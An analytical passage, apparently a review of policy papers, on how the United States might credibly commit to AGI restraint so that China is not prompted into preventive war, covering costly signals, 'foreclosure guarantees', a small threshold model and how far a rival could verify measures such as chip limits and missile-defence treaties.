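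Frelinger and Mueller wrote for the United States, but the strategy would do more to avert a preventive war if China followed it. A country confident that it could survive its rival's AGI would have little reason to attack. An American government that took this seriously would want China's nuclear deterrent to remain secure, which would be hard to defend in Congress. But *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win a nuclear war.

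### A promise not to trample

*Demonstrating Restraint* directly addresses the commitment problem. It calls it "trampling" when the United States uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, which is what a rival would fear most. Under a policy of restraint, the United States would decide not to do this and convince others that it has decided so.

One method is a costly signal, an action that an aggressive government would be unwilling to take. The American government could promise publicly to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. AGI makes such signals weaker in two ways:

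- **Power shift.** A cost that matters today may be trivial to a country that dominates the world. If breaking a promise costs a government 5 and dominance is worth 100 to it, even an aggressive government would make the promise, wait and then break it.
- **Type shift.** A sincere government can lose an election, or its members can change their minds once they have overwhelming power.

A "foreclosure guarantee" would avoid both problems by making trampling very difficult or impossible, even if a later government wanted to do it. Nobody yet knows how to build one that would reassure a frightened rival, and the paper's more ambitious ideas depend partly on technology that does not exist.

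Its strongest reply is that restraint does not have to be perfectly credible, because a rival may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States will get one. Suppose the rival attacks only if it sees more than a 44 percent chance of being trampled, the threshold in the small model when its loss from war is 3. If it gives those two conditions a 60 percent chance each, the combined chance is 36 percent, and it will not attack whatever it thinks of American intentions. If it gives them 80 percent each, the United States has to convince it that the chance of being trampled if the Americans had the advantage is below 69 percent. If it is certain of both, the figure is 44 percent.

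A promise also needs to last only until the rival catches up or finds another source of strength, so even a modest commitment can be useful. The exception is an intelligence explosion, in which the rival might not expect ever to catch up.

Some Americans would object to any concession to an adversary. The argument for restraint is that it serves American interests, because a war with a near-equal would be terrible even if the United States won. That is a good argument for anyone who thinks preventive war is a real danger, but a government that thought China was bluffing would see little to gain from restraint.

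### Whether a rival could verify restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* lists several measures that the United States could start without a technical breakthrough. A rival could verify only part of each measure, usually the less important part.

| Measure | What a rival could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Public diplomacy | What the government promised | Whether a later government would keep the promise |
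| Rules on sovereignty in the documents that guide AI models' behaviour | The published rules | Whether a secret military model follows them |
| Hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities | The chips, if inspectors may examine them | Whether the government has other chips elsewhere |
| Changes to war powers | The text of the law | Whether Congress would repeal it in a crisis |

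Even if the American government sincerely promised restraint, a private company might still build the dangerous system, and Chinese leaders might not see much difference between the company and the government. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power.

More inspection would help, but inspectors who can confirm what a data centre is doing also learn where it is vulnerable, and perhaps how to copy its work. Mazarr recommends being open about American policy while concealing AI sites, but this becomes hard once a rival wants to see the sites too. A government that feared sabotage would be least willing to admit inspectors during a crisis, when its rival would most want them.

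Limits on the weapons that AI might make possible would be easier to verify. To disarm a nuclear rival, the leader would probably need large numbers of missile interceptors or submarine detectors, which are much harder to hide than software. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, and each used satellites to check that the other complied. The treaty lasted 30 years before the United States withdrew. That might be long enough for a lagging state to catch up in AI, but a similar treaty could not rule out a cyberattack on that state's nuclear command systems, because such an attack requires no launchers that satellites could count.
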